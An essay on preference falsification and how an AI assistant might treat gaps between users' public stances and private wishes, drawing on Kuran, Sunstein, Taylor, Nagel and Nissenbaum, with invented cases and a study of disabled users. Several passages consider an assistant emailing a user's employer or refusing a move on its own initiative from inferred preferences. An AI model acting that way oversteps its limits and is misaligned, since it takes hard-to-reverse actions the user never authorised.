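# When people hide what they want: preference falsification and AI preference inference

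## Private preferences, public stances and what an AI sees

Preference falsification means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. For example, an employee might applaud a reorganisation she thinks is foolish, or a citizen of a one-party state might march in honour of a leader he despises. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and published a book about it in 1995, with case studies of Communist rule in Eastern Europe, the Indian caste system and affirmative action in the United States. He wanted to know how arrangements that many people dislike can seem popular for decades.

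Researchers used to rely on indirect evidence of the gap between what people say and what they want, from secret ballots, anonymous surveys or the confessions that follow a change of regime. An AI assistant with access to someone's chats, mail and searches may now have a record of both what the person told others and what they asked for in private. People disagree about what the assistant should do with the difference, partly because they are unclear about what a private preference is.

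### What counts as falsification

*Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) models a society that decides its policies by open voting while pressure groups compete for support. Each person has a private preference, which he would express in a secret ballot, but may advocate something different in public. People falsify their preferences when they gain more than they lose by it, so a policy that few of them want can attract strong public support. Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, relied less on voting to define these preferences. In the passage reproduced in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, the private preference is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures", and the public preference is what he conveys to others. Falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

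A public stance, which Kuran calls a public preference, is anything a person says or does about a matter in front of an audience. A private preference is what the person would choose or say if no audience could reward or punish them for it. Describing someone's private preference therefore means making a claim about how they would behave in a situation that may never arise. The preference may not be wise or settled, or any more truly the person's own than their public stance.

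The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made that last point against Kuran in a review of *Private Truths, Public Lies* for The New Republic. He argued that family, neighbours and publicly repeated claims do much to shape what people want in private, so private preferences aren't automatically the "true" ones. Someone ashamed of a private wish may even express his considered judgement in public and his worse impulses at home. Kuran's definition still holds, because it requires only a difference between the two settings, but the word "falsification" is harder to defend and is best read as a technical term that implies no judgement.

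In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), Kuran included in his definition of preference falsification the intent to manipulate how others perceive one's motivations or dispositions. That intent distinguishes falsification from several things that resemble it.

Self-censorship is the concept closest to preference falsification. A self-censor only withholds a preference, while a falsifier may, as Kuran put it in the interview, join the conversation on the side opposite to his own. Kuran gave the example of an economics department where he had once taught, which was under pressure to hire more women. Most members were willing, but some said privately that they worried a search limited to women might sacrifice quality. Nobody raised this worry in the department meeting. If the doubters only kept quiet, they were censoring themselves, but a doubter who praised the plan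 would have been falsifying his preference. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, explains such silence as a sensible response to incentives, because people who speak unguardedly risk being judged for the kind of person they seem to be, as well as having their arguments refuted.

Self-censorship and preference falsification can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Threshold Disclosure* (Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) reports a voting experiment at UC Berkeley on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Public voting nearly doubled abstention and reduced support for the stigmatised option. A voter who abstains when observed has censored herself and one who votes the other way has falsified her preference, so the fall in support can come from either. The difference matters for an AI assistant because a user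 who has only kept quiet has left no public stance to defer to, unless others took the silence as agreement, as they often take a nod in a meeting.

A kind motive doesn't determine whether a lie is preference falsification. A relative who tells a dying man that his test results look encouraging is not falsifying a preference, because she is lying about a fact rather than her own wishes. A wedding guest who praises a meal he disliked may be just as kind, but he is hiding a preference because his hosts are present.

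Strategic voting does not meet the definition of preference falsification either, but for the opposite reason. A voter who prefers candidate A votes for B because she sees that A cannot win. Her vote does not match her preference, but nobody is watching her, and she is responding to the odds rather than to what others think of her. She would be falsifying her preference if she told a group of B's admirers that B had been her first choice all along.

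### Looking good to others and to oneself

Survey researchers use a related concept, social desirability bias, which is the tendency to give answers that make people look good to others or to themselves. It is broader than preference falsification in one respect, because it distorts reports of fact, such as how much people drink or whether they voted, as well as reports of what they want. Psychologists commonly divide it into impression management, in which respondents shade their answers for whoever will hear them, and self-deception, in which respondents believe their flattering answers.

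Suppose two people tell an interviewer that they would love to spend more time volunteering, though neither ever does any. One knows she would rather stay at home, but says otherwise because the interviewer seems like someone who volunteers. The other sincerely thinks of himself as a volunteer whom circumstances keep delaying. If the interviewer were removed and anonymity guaranteed, her answer would change but his would not, because he was seeking his own approval rather than the interviewer's.

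Only impression management leaves a private preference that the person knows about. In self-deception, the two parts of the definition, what one would choose unobserved and what one would say unobserved, conflict. Even in private, the man would say he wants to volunteer but would not choose to do it. An assistant that infers from his calendar that he does not want to volunteer has made an estimate, not discovered a secret. He would deny it in good faith, and he might be right, since his circumstances may have kept him from volunteering.

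Private preferences can also change over a lifetime. According to Ross and Wang's (2025) account of Kuran's theory in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, people who keep expressing a false preference sometimes bring their private preference into line with it, which removes the strain between what they say and what they think. After such a change, a chat log from two years ago would record a private preference the person no longer holds.

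### The price of misrepresenting oneself

Why does anyone pay the cost of pretending, and why does anyone refuse? Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wrote the trade-off down in a form simple enough to compute. Political positions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the government at 0 and the opposition at 1. A person has a private preference x somewhere on the line and chooses a public stance y. The value of that stance to the person is

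V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

where R is reputational utility, what one gains from being known to hold y, and N is the utility of integrity, which rises as the stance comes closer to the private preference. The inner cost of pretending is the integrity given up, N(1) − N(1 − |x − y|). It is zero for someone who speaks his mind and largest for someone who publicly takes the position furthest from his own.

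In this model, a person gains more reputation from backing the government when a larger share of people publicly back it, and the same holds for the opposition. A stance anywhere between the two gains no reputation. Kuran admits that this is an extreme simplification and defends it by observing that political parties deal harshly with freethinkers. As a result, nobody in the model compromises between their private preference, x, and a party's position. Anyone who takes a middle stance gives up all reputation, so they may as well choose x and keep their integrity. The only stances to compare are therefore 0, 1 and x. To keep the algebra short, Kuran then assumes that at least one of the two parties' positions is always a better choice than x.

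Some invented numbers show how it works. Let N simply equal the closeness of stance to preference, and take a person at x = 0.8, who privately rejects most of what the government stands for. The reward for siding with the government is 0.9 and for siding with the opposition 0.1. Supporting the government is then worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, supporting the opposition 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and speaking his own mind 0 + 1 = 1. He supports the government. Let the government's favours shrink until that reward is 0.6, and the three values become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. He now says what he thinks, or joins the opposition if independence is off the table. His stance has leapt most of the way across the line while his private preference has not moved at all. (Kuran's explanation of sudden revolutions is this leap repeated among people who take their cue from one another.)

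Kuran's model includes integrity, which Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution left out. In Tullock's theory, people change sides as soon as the rewards favour doing so. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once as his defeat grew likely, and that some held out, at great peril, even after he fell. In his model, those who privately favoured the Shah most would have sacrificed the most integrity by pretending otherwise, so it took a larger reward or threat to make them switch.

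Kuran acknowledges that the equation leaves out any utility from the outcome, because one voice among millions has a negligible effect on which government rules. In the terms of the 1995 book, as Ross and Wang set them out, people get intrinsic utility from having what they want, reputational utility from how others respond and expressive utility from being sincere. Kuran drops intrinsic utility when he analyses what people choose to say. This is reasonable for a demonstrator in a capital city, but it fails in small groups, where one person's stated preference can change the outcome. Kuran's example for Hidden Brain was an evening among friends at which each guest, wishing to seem cooperative, says that a film would be nice, and they all sit through a film that few or none wanted to see. When the audience is five people or one employer, someone who falsifies a preference may end up with the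 unwanted thing he asked for, as well as a bad conscience.

### A simplified formula

Kuran's either-or suits party loyalty. A good deal of everyday misreporting is a matter of degree, and a simple average captures the idea better. The formula that follows is an illustration and not Kuran's own:

statement = (x + b·g) / (1 + b)

Here x is the private preference and g is what the speaker thinks the audience expects, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The audience weight, b, is how strongly the expected reaction of others pulls the statement away from the private preference.

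To derive the formula above, suppose that a speaker who states s feels discomfort both at straying from her own view and at disappointing the audience. Suppose also that each discomfort grows with the square of the distance, and that the second counts b times as much as the first. She then picks the s that minimises (s − x)² + b(s − g)². Setting the derivative, 2(s − x) + 2b(s − g), to zero and solving for s gives the weighted average.

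Suppose an employee, Maya, works for a firm that is opening an office in another city. On a scale of how much she wants to stay where she is, her private preference is 80. She believes her colleagues expect about 20, since ambitious people move. With b = 3, she states a preference of (80 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 35, and her colleagues think she leans towards going. If she didn't care what anyone thought, b would be 0 and she would say 80. At b = 1 she would say 50, and at b = 9 she would say 26, which is almost indistinguishable from enthusiasm for the move. To work out the 80 from the 35, listeners would need to know both b and g, which they seldom do.

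Neither b nor g is a fixed trait of Maya's. Kuran remarks in the Hidden Brain interview that a person may tell a spouse or close friend their private preference and express a very different one in public, so the same x can lead to a different statement for each audience. Maya's g is only her guess, so it may be wrong. Ross and Wang distinguish preference falsification from pluralistic ignorance, which originally meant holding mistaken beliefs about how others in one's group behave. Preference falsification concerns what people say and pluralistic ignorance what they believe, but the two often occur together. For example, every one of Maya's colleagues may privately be at 80 but say 35 because of what the others seem to want.

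In *Acceptable Discourse*, a later economic model of social pressure on opinion, people also want both esteem and consistency with their private views. The model adds a reason why opinions affect esteem: listeners treat an opinion as evidence about the speaker's values, and judge those values. This helps to explain why b can be large even when the topic is minor. Maya's colleagues have no great stake in where she lives, but they may well draw conclusions about her commitment to the firm.

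The formula is limited because many questions don't allow an intermediate answer like 35. If Maya's manager asks for a yes or a no, she has to choose one or the other, as in Kuran's model.

### What an assistant has to go on

Preference inference is an AI's estimate of what a person wants, based on their statements, choices and other behaviour. In Maya's case, the evidence might include a message telling her team she would gladly relocate, a private chat asking how to refuse, a search for her contract's notice period, a two-year lease renewal, and a relocation form left unopened in her inbox for three weeks. All of it bears on the same x, but each piece comes from a setting with its own audience and therefore its own pull.

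People make public statements under the full pressure of an audience. That pressure is presumably weaker in private chats, though someone who wants an assistant's good opinion, or who suspects that her employer can read the log, still has an audience of a sort. Searches have almost no rhetorical purpose, which makes them more trustworthy, but they don't show why someone is searching. Maya might be looking up notice periods for her brother. Economists have long trusted choices over talk because choosing means giving something up. But people also choose in front of others, and a lease renewal that Maya's partner insisted on reveals the partner's preference at least as much as hers.

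Silence is the hardest input to interpret. The unopened form may mean reluctance or a busy month. Bursztyn and Fasnacht found that abstention rose under public voting, which suggests that abstaining carries some information. But a shift in a group's abstention rate does not identify which abstainers had something to hide, and an assistant dealing with one user has no rate to look at, only one unopened form.

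### Three invented cases

Maya's is the easiest of three invented cases that illustrate the possible responses. She tells her colleagues that she would gladly relocate and asks her assistant how to refuse. The gap between her public stance and her private preference is purely impression management, because she knows what she wants, has told the assistant plainly, and has asked for help with it. Keeping up the pretence also has practical consequences for her. Kuran could set aside intrinsic utility, the value a person gets from the outcome itself, for one citizen among millions, but it matters for an employee who may have to move if she says yes. She has also had to give false reasons, telling people that her partner is excited about the new city. Kuran notes that falsifiers disguise the information underlying a preference as well as the preference itself. If the assistant drafts a refusal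 for her to send, the draft will have to account for what she said about her partner.

Daniel has publicly pledged a tenth of his income to charity. His friends congratulated him, and one or two made pledges too. Now he is privately looking for a way out. He asks his AI assistant whether such pledges are legally binding, what his budget would look like without the donations, and how other people have explained stopping. It is unclear whether he ever falsified his preferences. He may have made the pledge to impress his friends, or he may have meant it and then changed his mind. He may also want both to keep the money and to be a man who gives it away. Sunstein complained that Kuran's notion of a preference doesn't adequately account for preferences about preferences, and gave the example of someone who dislikes opera but wishes he liked it. Daniel may dislike giving and wish he liked it. If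 so, he could have made the pledge in public so that his friends' expectations would hold him to it when he wanted to stop.

A landlord publicly endorses equal treatment of applicants but privately wants to avoid tenants of one ethnic group. In his chats, he asks the assistant for screening criteria that would have this effect without mentioning ethnicity. Under the definitions, his position is the same as Maya's, with a private preference, an audience that expects something else, and an audience weight large enough to change what he says. The cases differ in who is harmed if the private preference wins. Social pressure is making Maya give up her home city, while the pressure on the landlord protects people who need somewhere to live. Sunstein's review in The New Republic discusses a similar case. He wrote that a racist's private views may come from family or local attitudes and not be genuine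 in any deep sense, and that the public taboo on expressing them may be a good corrective. He added that some racists are ashamed of their racism, so their public statements are closer to what they think is right. The assistant can't tell from the landlord's request whether he is ashamed or only careful.

An assistant that detects the gap in any of these cases could act on the private preference and help the person get what they would choose if nobody were watching. It could keep that preference confidential, so that nothing it says or does lets the colleagues, friends or applicants infer it. Or it could defer to the public stance and treat what the person has said and done in front of others as its instructions.

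## The case for acting on the private preference

If Maya had agreed at gunpoint to relocate, nobody would expect her assistant to book the removal van. One argument for acting on private preferences is that ordinary social pressure differs from such threats only in degree. Another, which doesn't depend on any threat, is that Maya asked her assistant to help her refuse and never asked it to help her move.

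### Statements made under threat

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion*, coercion voids contracts, marriages and waivers of responsibility, and courts should discount coerced confessions, guilty pleas and testimony. A coerced confession is poor evidence that the person did anything. Maya's announcement that she would gladly relocate resembles both a coerced contract and a coerced confession, since it is a sort of agreement to move and also a report of what she wants.

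We normally take a person's word about what is good for her because she knows more about it than we do, and because what she says depends on what she wants. Under threat, she would say the same thing whatever she wanted, so we can learn from her words only what the threatener wants to hear. An assistant that treats those words as instructions lets the threatener use her calendar, mail and money.

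Under the weighted-average formula, milder pressure has the same effect to a lesser extent. In the invented example with an audience weight of 9, Maya privately had a preference of 80 but stated 26. If her private preference were only 40, she would state 22, so halving her wish to stay changes her statement by 4 points. If her private preference were still 80 but she thought her colleagues expected 60 rather than 20, she would state 62, which is a change of 36 points. An assistant that acted on her statement would mostly be serving her guess about what her colleagues want.

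Police and courts make this mistake, with grave results, when they believe false confessions. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that this wrongs the people who confessed. She calls the wrong agential testimonial injustice: giving someone's words unwarranted credibility when the means of obtaining them denied or subverted the speaker's agency. In remarks reported by the University of Rochester, Lackey says that people still believe a confession after the person denies it and explains that it was coerced, and that it can outweigh conflicting DNA evidence. A review of her 2023 book, *Criminal Testimonial Injustice*, describes a similar pattern in how people treat sexual assault victims, doubting them when they report the assault and believing them more when they recant. An assistant that followed Maya's public yes over her private no just because the yes was on the record would be making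 a much milder version of the same error.

But it matters how much milder the pressure is. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and separates it from persuasion and manipulation. Colleagues who admire ambitious people haven't threatened anyone. Joseph Millum, writing on coercion by third parties, suggests that the degree of pressure and the presence of wrongdoing both affect whether a victim's consent is valid. By that standard, the landlord's public commitment to equal treatment stands, because nobody wrongs him by pressuring him, even if the pressure is heavy. Daniel's friends did nothing wrong by congratulating him. Even Maya's agreement would be void only if her firm had gone beyond what it may fairly do, for example by threatening to sack her in breach of her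 contract.

The point about evidence reaches further than the point about consent. A host who asks his guests whether they enjoyed dinner wrongs nobody and still learns very little. In the same way, Maya's enthusiasm is weak evidence of her wishes even if her firm has behaved impeccably. That gives an assistant good reason to look at what else she has said, though it falls well short of the gunpoint case, where her public words count for nothing. (Some of her wish to please her colleagues may also be a real want.)

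### What the assistant was asked to do

One reason to act on the private preference is that the user expressed it in a request to the assistant. Maya told her team that she would gladly relocate, but she asked her assistant how to refuse. Only the second was a request to the assistant. Similarly, if a client praises a settlement at a dinner party and then asks their solicitor at the office to contest it, the solicitor knows which instruction to follow without having to decide which statement reflects the client's true self.

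This argument holds even if Sunstein is right, against Kuran, that private preferences aren't automatically the true ones. Maya is entitled to ask for help with staying or with looking willing, regardless of which wish is more authentic, and she asked for help with staying.

However, this argument applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Maya's search for her notice period was addressed to a search engine, and the unopened relocation form to nobody, so neither is an instruction to the assistant. Some people have also given their assistants conflicting instructions. Suppose that Daniel, when he made his pledge, told his assistant to talk him back into it if he ever wavered. Both that request and his present one are private and addressed to the assistant, so the argument gives no reason to follow one over the other. The landlord's request is also an instruction to the assistant, but the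 assistant may refuse it, as anyone may refuse a request, and the instruction doesn't give the assistant permission to harm the applicants.

### Taylor's argument about reported values

A more radical argument for favouring private preferences comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people value. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in the field, in both theory and practice, defines human values in terms of preferences. If most of the preferences people report are false, that approach could aim powerful systems at things nobody wants. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that most reported preferences are false in *Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. In her view, social pressure distorts reports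 so much that, "with rare exceptions", people report values that are not intrinsic to them.

Taylor asks whether aliens trying to infer human values should study individuals or collective products such as legal codes, religious laws and internet protocols. She thinks they would lose far less by studying individuals. When two computers open a connection, the protocol requires a set reply to the first message. This rule exists to make communication possible and reflects no deep human value. Many collective rules similarly let people who want different things get along without changing what they want. Collective statements can also become circular. If everyone says they want the common good, and the common good is an average of what everyone says they want, the phrase refers mostly to itself.

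Taylor also uses an argument about spite to infer that collective values are more likely than individual ones to contain irreconcilable conflicts. If each of 100 competitors can use one unit of energy to destroy ten units of someone else's, an individual who does so loses one unit while the average rival loses about a tenth of a unit, so the attacker falls behind. If there are only two teams, the attacker loses one unit and its only rival loses ten, so the attacker's share of the total grows. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that spite is more advantageous between two sides than among many. A commenter on the post mentioned evidence that individuals spite one another too. Another objection in the comments was that Taylor conflates values nobody holds with values that individuals do hold but can pursue only in groups. For example, the members of a choir may want very much to sing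 together.

Taylor then describes a filter on what people say about the good. An academic who writes about ethics has to be paid and has to offer definitions that colleagues will accept. If he would lose his job over a heretical definition, readers should expect few heretical papers, whatever academics privately think. This is Kuran's reputational utility applied to philosophy. It is a sound reason to discount published agreement, but it doesn't establish how much of that agreement is false.

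For the claim that falsification is common, the post relies on seven signs, which Taylor calls "intuition pumps":

- Stated values differ between historical periods by more than human genes have changed.
- People say they have no preference, for instance about restaurants, when the options would give them quite different experiences.
- Stated values depart from the predictions of evolutionary psychology, as when people call sexual repression good.
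- Children express values that are less specific to their culture than those of adults.
- People say they want things and lack the motivation to pursue them.
- Many people feel that life is meaningless, or suffer persistent depression.
- Schools train pupils to use language to please authority figures.

Falsification could produce all of these, but so could other things. Values may change between centuries because people learn or their circumstances change, and adults may have acquired their values sincerely. A want that someone never acts on may still be sincere, like the would-be volunteer's. Depression has many causes. Taylor also cites two writers' estimates, neither of which is a measurement. Michael Vassar thinks most adults radically falsify their preferences, and Venkatesh Rao puts 80% of people in a class that Taylor describes as acting from defensiveness.

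Taylor's argument depends more on evolutionary psychology than on its other appeals, because she uses it to say which preferences are real. She quotes with approval the writer Michelle Reilly's rule that if someone claims values other than those she thinks would have maximised her inclusive fitness (roughly, the survival of her genes through herself and her relatives) in the ancestral environment, the claim is presumably a lie, an error or a sign of falsification imposed by culture. Critics of evolutionary psychology have long said that its hypotheses can't be tested. *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable* (2026) answers them by describing hypotheses that tests have refuted, including one about shifts in mate preferences around ovulation and one that explained male homosexuality by altruism towards kin. This is a reasonable defence of the field, but it weakens Reilly's rule, because a person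 whose stated values contradict a testable prediction may simply be evidence against it. The rule would be no better supported if the predictions were untestable, since they would then be no guide to what anybody wants.

Even a correct account of how a value evolved wouldn't settle whether to trust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge them, which is the reverse of treating those origins as evidence that the values are authentic. Taylor concedes that building on evolved values means accepting past selection in a "might makes right" way, but she replies that this is a problem only for someone looking for values that would suit any mind at all.

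Her best-known conclusion is that people who deeply falsify their preferences probably can't build an aligned AI. Suppose an institution makes all its staff pursue a goal designed by a committee. Unless the committee has worked out what humans value, which would be extremely hard, the staff are working towards something else. Giving them the goal "make friendly AI" doesn't help, because the phrase means nothing until someone connects it to something they actually want. So the project needs at least one person who plans from their own values, especially when deciding how to define human values.

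The part about the committee is supported by an argument, but the claim that falsifiers can't do the connecting is mostly assertion. It also fits badly with Kuran's account, in which the falsifier knows what he wants and conceals it. The claim holds only for people who have hidden their wants from themselves, and Taylor suggests that people under threat sometimes hide the threat from their own consciousness. Her evidence that this affects alignment research is largely personal. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls being afraid that people would think her crazy for having ideas that were too weird, when she thought the problem required weird philosophy. Her account of how fear can spoil research is believable, but it describes one researcher's experience.

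An assistant's designer could take from Taylor the advice to look to the individual and be wary of statements made for an audience. The stronger thesis, that falsification reaches into consciousness, would undermine the case for helping Maya. Her private request to the assistant would be suspect too, and the assistant could justify overruling almost anything she said by appealing to a theory of what she really wants. But Taylor writes that treating people as having interests of their own requires either talking with them or "extreme, unprecedented advances in psychology". She also wants people to pursue their values under rules that leave room for others to do the same, which would not support helping the landlord with his screening criteria.

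### Answering, advising and taking steps

"Acting on" a private preference can mean quite different things. The case for it is strongest when the assistant does the least, which is to answer a private request. Maya asks how to refuse, and the assistant explains her options and drafts a message that addresses what she said about her partner's excitement. It infers almost nothing, because she has told it what she wants, and her public stance gives it no reason to hold back. If it instead reminded her how keen she had sounded in front of her team, it would be helping her colleagues pressure her.

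An assistant can also tailor advice without being asked. Suppose Maya asks only for help with a timetable for the move and has never mentioned refusing. The assistant has seen her renew her lease for two years and search for her notice period, so it adds the last date on which she can withdraw. People under pressure may not dare to ask, so advice like this could help those who most need it. But Maya didn't request it, and the assistant may have misread the signs, since both the lease and the search could have other explanations. It is better to offer something useful whether or not she wants to move. A withdrawal date belongs in any sensible timetable, but a paragraph on how to tell her manager she has changed her mind would assume that she has.

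Acting in the world is a much bigger step. An assistant with access to Maya's mail could write to human resources to decline the move, or take her name off the list of volunteers. If she reads the draft and says "send it", the assistant is only carrying out her decision. The difficulty arises when she has given it only a general instruction, such as to look after her career, and it concludes from her chats that she would want the refusal sent. Even if it is right about her preference, it may be wrong about whether she wants to act on it, and its actions could expose what she has kept to herself.

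### Moods and timing

A private preference may not last. Maya may have quarrelled with the colleague who would run the new office just before she asked how to refuse, and she might change her mind by Monday. The assistant may also have helped to create the preference. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people build their preferences partly through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to them, so it is a mistake to treat preferences as fixed targets. If Maya voices a doubt and the assistant drafts a firm, well-argued refusal for her, the doubt may become a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.

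Someone whose preference is stable may still want to choose when to reveal it. Maya might be waiting for her bonus, or for a more senior colleague to refuse first. In Kuran's model she is weighing reputation against integrity, and she knows far more about both than her assistant does. The argument from threats doesn't answer this. A hostage who praises his captors on camera doesn't want a friend to tell them he didn't mean it, because knowing that someone spoke under threat doesn't make it safe to contradict him.

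A defender of acting can reply that most useful help is reversible. The assistant can draft Maya's refusal without sending it, list what she would lose by waiting, and let her come back to it next week. She can then delete the draft if the mood has passed, or choose when to send it if it hasn't. This seems right for nearly everything short of taking action in the world, and it means an assistant can help Maya without first deciding which of her preferences is the real one.

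The reply fails in some cases. Maya can withdraw a refusal an hour after it reaches her manager, but her manager will still know about it. An unasked hint can be irreversible in a smaller way, because she may realise that the assistant has been drawing conclusions from her lease and write to it more guardedly from then on. Small reversible acts also add up. If the assistant offers her a slightly better refusal every week for two months, the effect on her preference may remain even after she deletes the drafts.

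Deadlines cause the most trouble. Suppose Maya's agreement becomes binding at five o'clock on Friday. If her draft refusal is still unsent then, she has accepted the move. The assistant can warn her early and often, but if she doesn't answer, it must either refuse on her behalf or let the deadline pass, and she can't easily undo either. The argument from threats gives it some reason to refuse, since her public yes was weak evidence of what she wanted. She had asked for help with refusing, but she may have had her own reasons for not sending the draft.

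## The case for keeping the private preference confidential

If Maya's assistant sends her refusal on Friday afternoon to beat the deadline, it spares her a move she doesn't want. It also tells her manager something she had decided not to tell him yet. People who favour confidentiality object to this even when she welcomes the result. They think Maya is entitled to present herself differently to her colleagues than to her partner or her assistant, and that only she should decide whether to share with one group what she has told another.

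Philosophers disagree about why people have that entitlement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some value privacy because it lets us control other people's access to us, while others, including Charles Fried and James Rachels, think we need it to have different kinds of relationships. If Maya had to tell her manager everything she told her partner, she could hardly be closer to one than to the other. Lowry Pressly, interviewed in The Honest Broker's *What Do You Have to Hide*, thinks choosing one's audiences is better called "confidentiality" or "secrecy" than "privacy". "Confidentiality" fits Maya's case because she has told her assistant what she wants and cares about who else finds out.

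People also conceal their preferences for different reasons. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* distinguishes a pure interest in concealing something from an instrumental one, which comes from fear that others will use the information. Maya's interest is mostly instrumental, and it would weaken if her firm could convince her that refusing wouldn't hurt her career. Daniel's may be pure, since he might be ashamed of abandoning his pledge even if his friends could do nothing to him.

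### Nagel on reticence

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1998 essay "Concealment and Exposure" argues that reticence lets people with conflicting inner lives live together. In one of his examples, a man at a cocktail party meets a writer whose latest book he has reviewed unfavourably. Neither mentions the review, and they talk a little stiffly about real estate. If the writer accused the reviewer of not having read the book, they would have to quarrel, and probably neither would persuade the other. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes the essay at length before criticising it.

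Nagel's explanation depends on the difference between knowing a fact and acknowledging it. Once someone acknowledges a fact in company, the others have to respond to it together. Until then, each can take it into account privately while the group gets on with other things. In Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie shows her husband that she knows of his affair by letting him see a broken bowl, and they never discuss the affair explicitly. Nagel thinks their intimacy would not survive that discussion. He also thinks reticence protects each person's inner life from exposure that would make it wither or force the person to distort it.

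Maya's manager may already suspect that she is reluctant. As long as neither of them mentions it, he can quietly offer the post to someone else. If her assistant emailed him about it, he might learn little he didn't already know, but he would have to do something about it.

Nagel's argument supports silence and politeness better than Maya's lie. He says polite formulas work because everyone knows what they leave out, and he finds flattery offensive when the flatterer means it to be believed. Maya wants her colleagues to believe that she would gladly relocate. Nagel gives her assistant a reason not to announce her wish to stay, but no reason to help her invent more details about her partner's excitement.

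### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides a procedure for deciding who may learn what, which Nagel doesn't offer. Under this theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many people wouldn't mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company. Maya's wishes matter under the theory, but so do the purposes of the setting and the interests of others, so it differs from the view that people should control all information about themselves.

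Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five parts: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, for example that the subject consents, that the recipient keeps it in confidence, or that a judge has issued a warrant. A change in any part can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Once a camera is installed, for instance, people who walk past are as visible as before but can no longer see who is watching.

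When a new practice breaks an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes that the norm should stand, then tests that presumption by asking who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, endangering themselves and others. Similarly, if users learned that an assistant passed their private wishes to their employers, they would write to it as guardedly as they speak to their employers, and it would have few candid requests to act on. The case for acting on private preferences therefore depends partly on keeping them confidential.

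Maya is the subject of all three flows below, which show one reasonable reading of the norms in her invented case.

| Recipient | Appropriate sender | Information | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Maya, or the assistant on her instruction | Her decision about the move | She chooses when to send it, before the deadline |
| Her partner | Maya | Her wish to stay | They are deciding together where to live |
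| The assistant in a later session | The assistant's stored memory | Her request for help with refusing | The new task concerns the move |

Her employer has an office to staff and a legitimate interest in knowing whether she will go. She can meet that interest by telling it her decision, without giving her reasons. Her wish is different information, since she could want to stay and still decide to go. The firm would benefit from hearing early that she is wavering, but she might lose a promotion as a result. If the firm provides the assistant, it may say that the staff handbook lets it read the logs. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that notice and consent are enough to make a flow of information appropriate. She also acknowledges a criticism of her presumption in favour of established practices, that they may simply be the ones powerful people prefer.

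Maya's partner has a much stronger claim to know what she wants, because the move would change both their lives. But the partner should hear it from Maya. If they share an assistant and the partner asks it whether to end the lease, the assistant can suggest that they decide together, which would be good advice whatever Maya wanted. Some of the information is also about the partner, because Maya has told her colleagues that her partner is excited about the new city.

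The third flow is less obvious because the information never reaches another person. However, the condition under which Maya shared it changes. She mentioned her reluctance so that the assistant could help with one task, but its memory keeps that information available for every task. A month later, she might ask for help with her annual review and receive an unexpectedly muted paragraph about her ambitions.

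### What disabled users tell an assistant that remembers

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) uses contextual integrity to study how disabled people decide what such an assistant should know. The participants were managing facts about themselves more than preferences, so the study doesn't measure preference falsification. But they faced Maya's problem of telling different audiences different things.

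The researchers interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. Five were blind or had low vision, six had mobility or physical disabilities, and eight reported more than one kind of disability. The lead author, who is disabled, conducted all the interviews over Zoom, and their median length was 62 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts and organised the results by the parts of contextual integrity.

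Participants usually told the assistant what they needed rather than what condition they had. To get suggestions for accessible outings, one mentioned using a wheelchair but never named the condition behind it. Another mentioned an anxiety disorder when asking for feedback on their writing, but saw no reason to mention it when formatting a bibliography.

How much participants disclosed depended on whom they thought they were telling. Six found it easier to tell an assistant than a person. One said that drivers had cancelled rides after learning that their passenger was blind. Three others thought mainly about the company that stores the chats, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. Taheri and colleagues caution that two of those three were among the lightest users, so inexperience may explain part of the difference. They also cite an American Foundation for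 the Blind survey in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI reader if a technology company would receive the images.

Seven participants were glad that assistants remembered things, because they didn't have to explain themselves again. But assistants also used these memories where they didn't belong. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Whenever it recommended a glass of water in the evening, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. When the same participant asked for somewhere to have dinner with a friend, the assistant said the suggestion didn't fit their diet, which the participant had discussed with a separate persona.

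Two participants judged such reminders by their relevance to the task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was using. By that standard, Maya's assistant could recall her reluctance when she asks about removal vans but not when she asks about her review. It would have to judge relevance when she asks. Eight participants discussed a setting on each message that controls whether the assistant remembers it. Four rejected the idea, one because they couldn't say in advance when a fact would matter.

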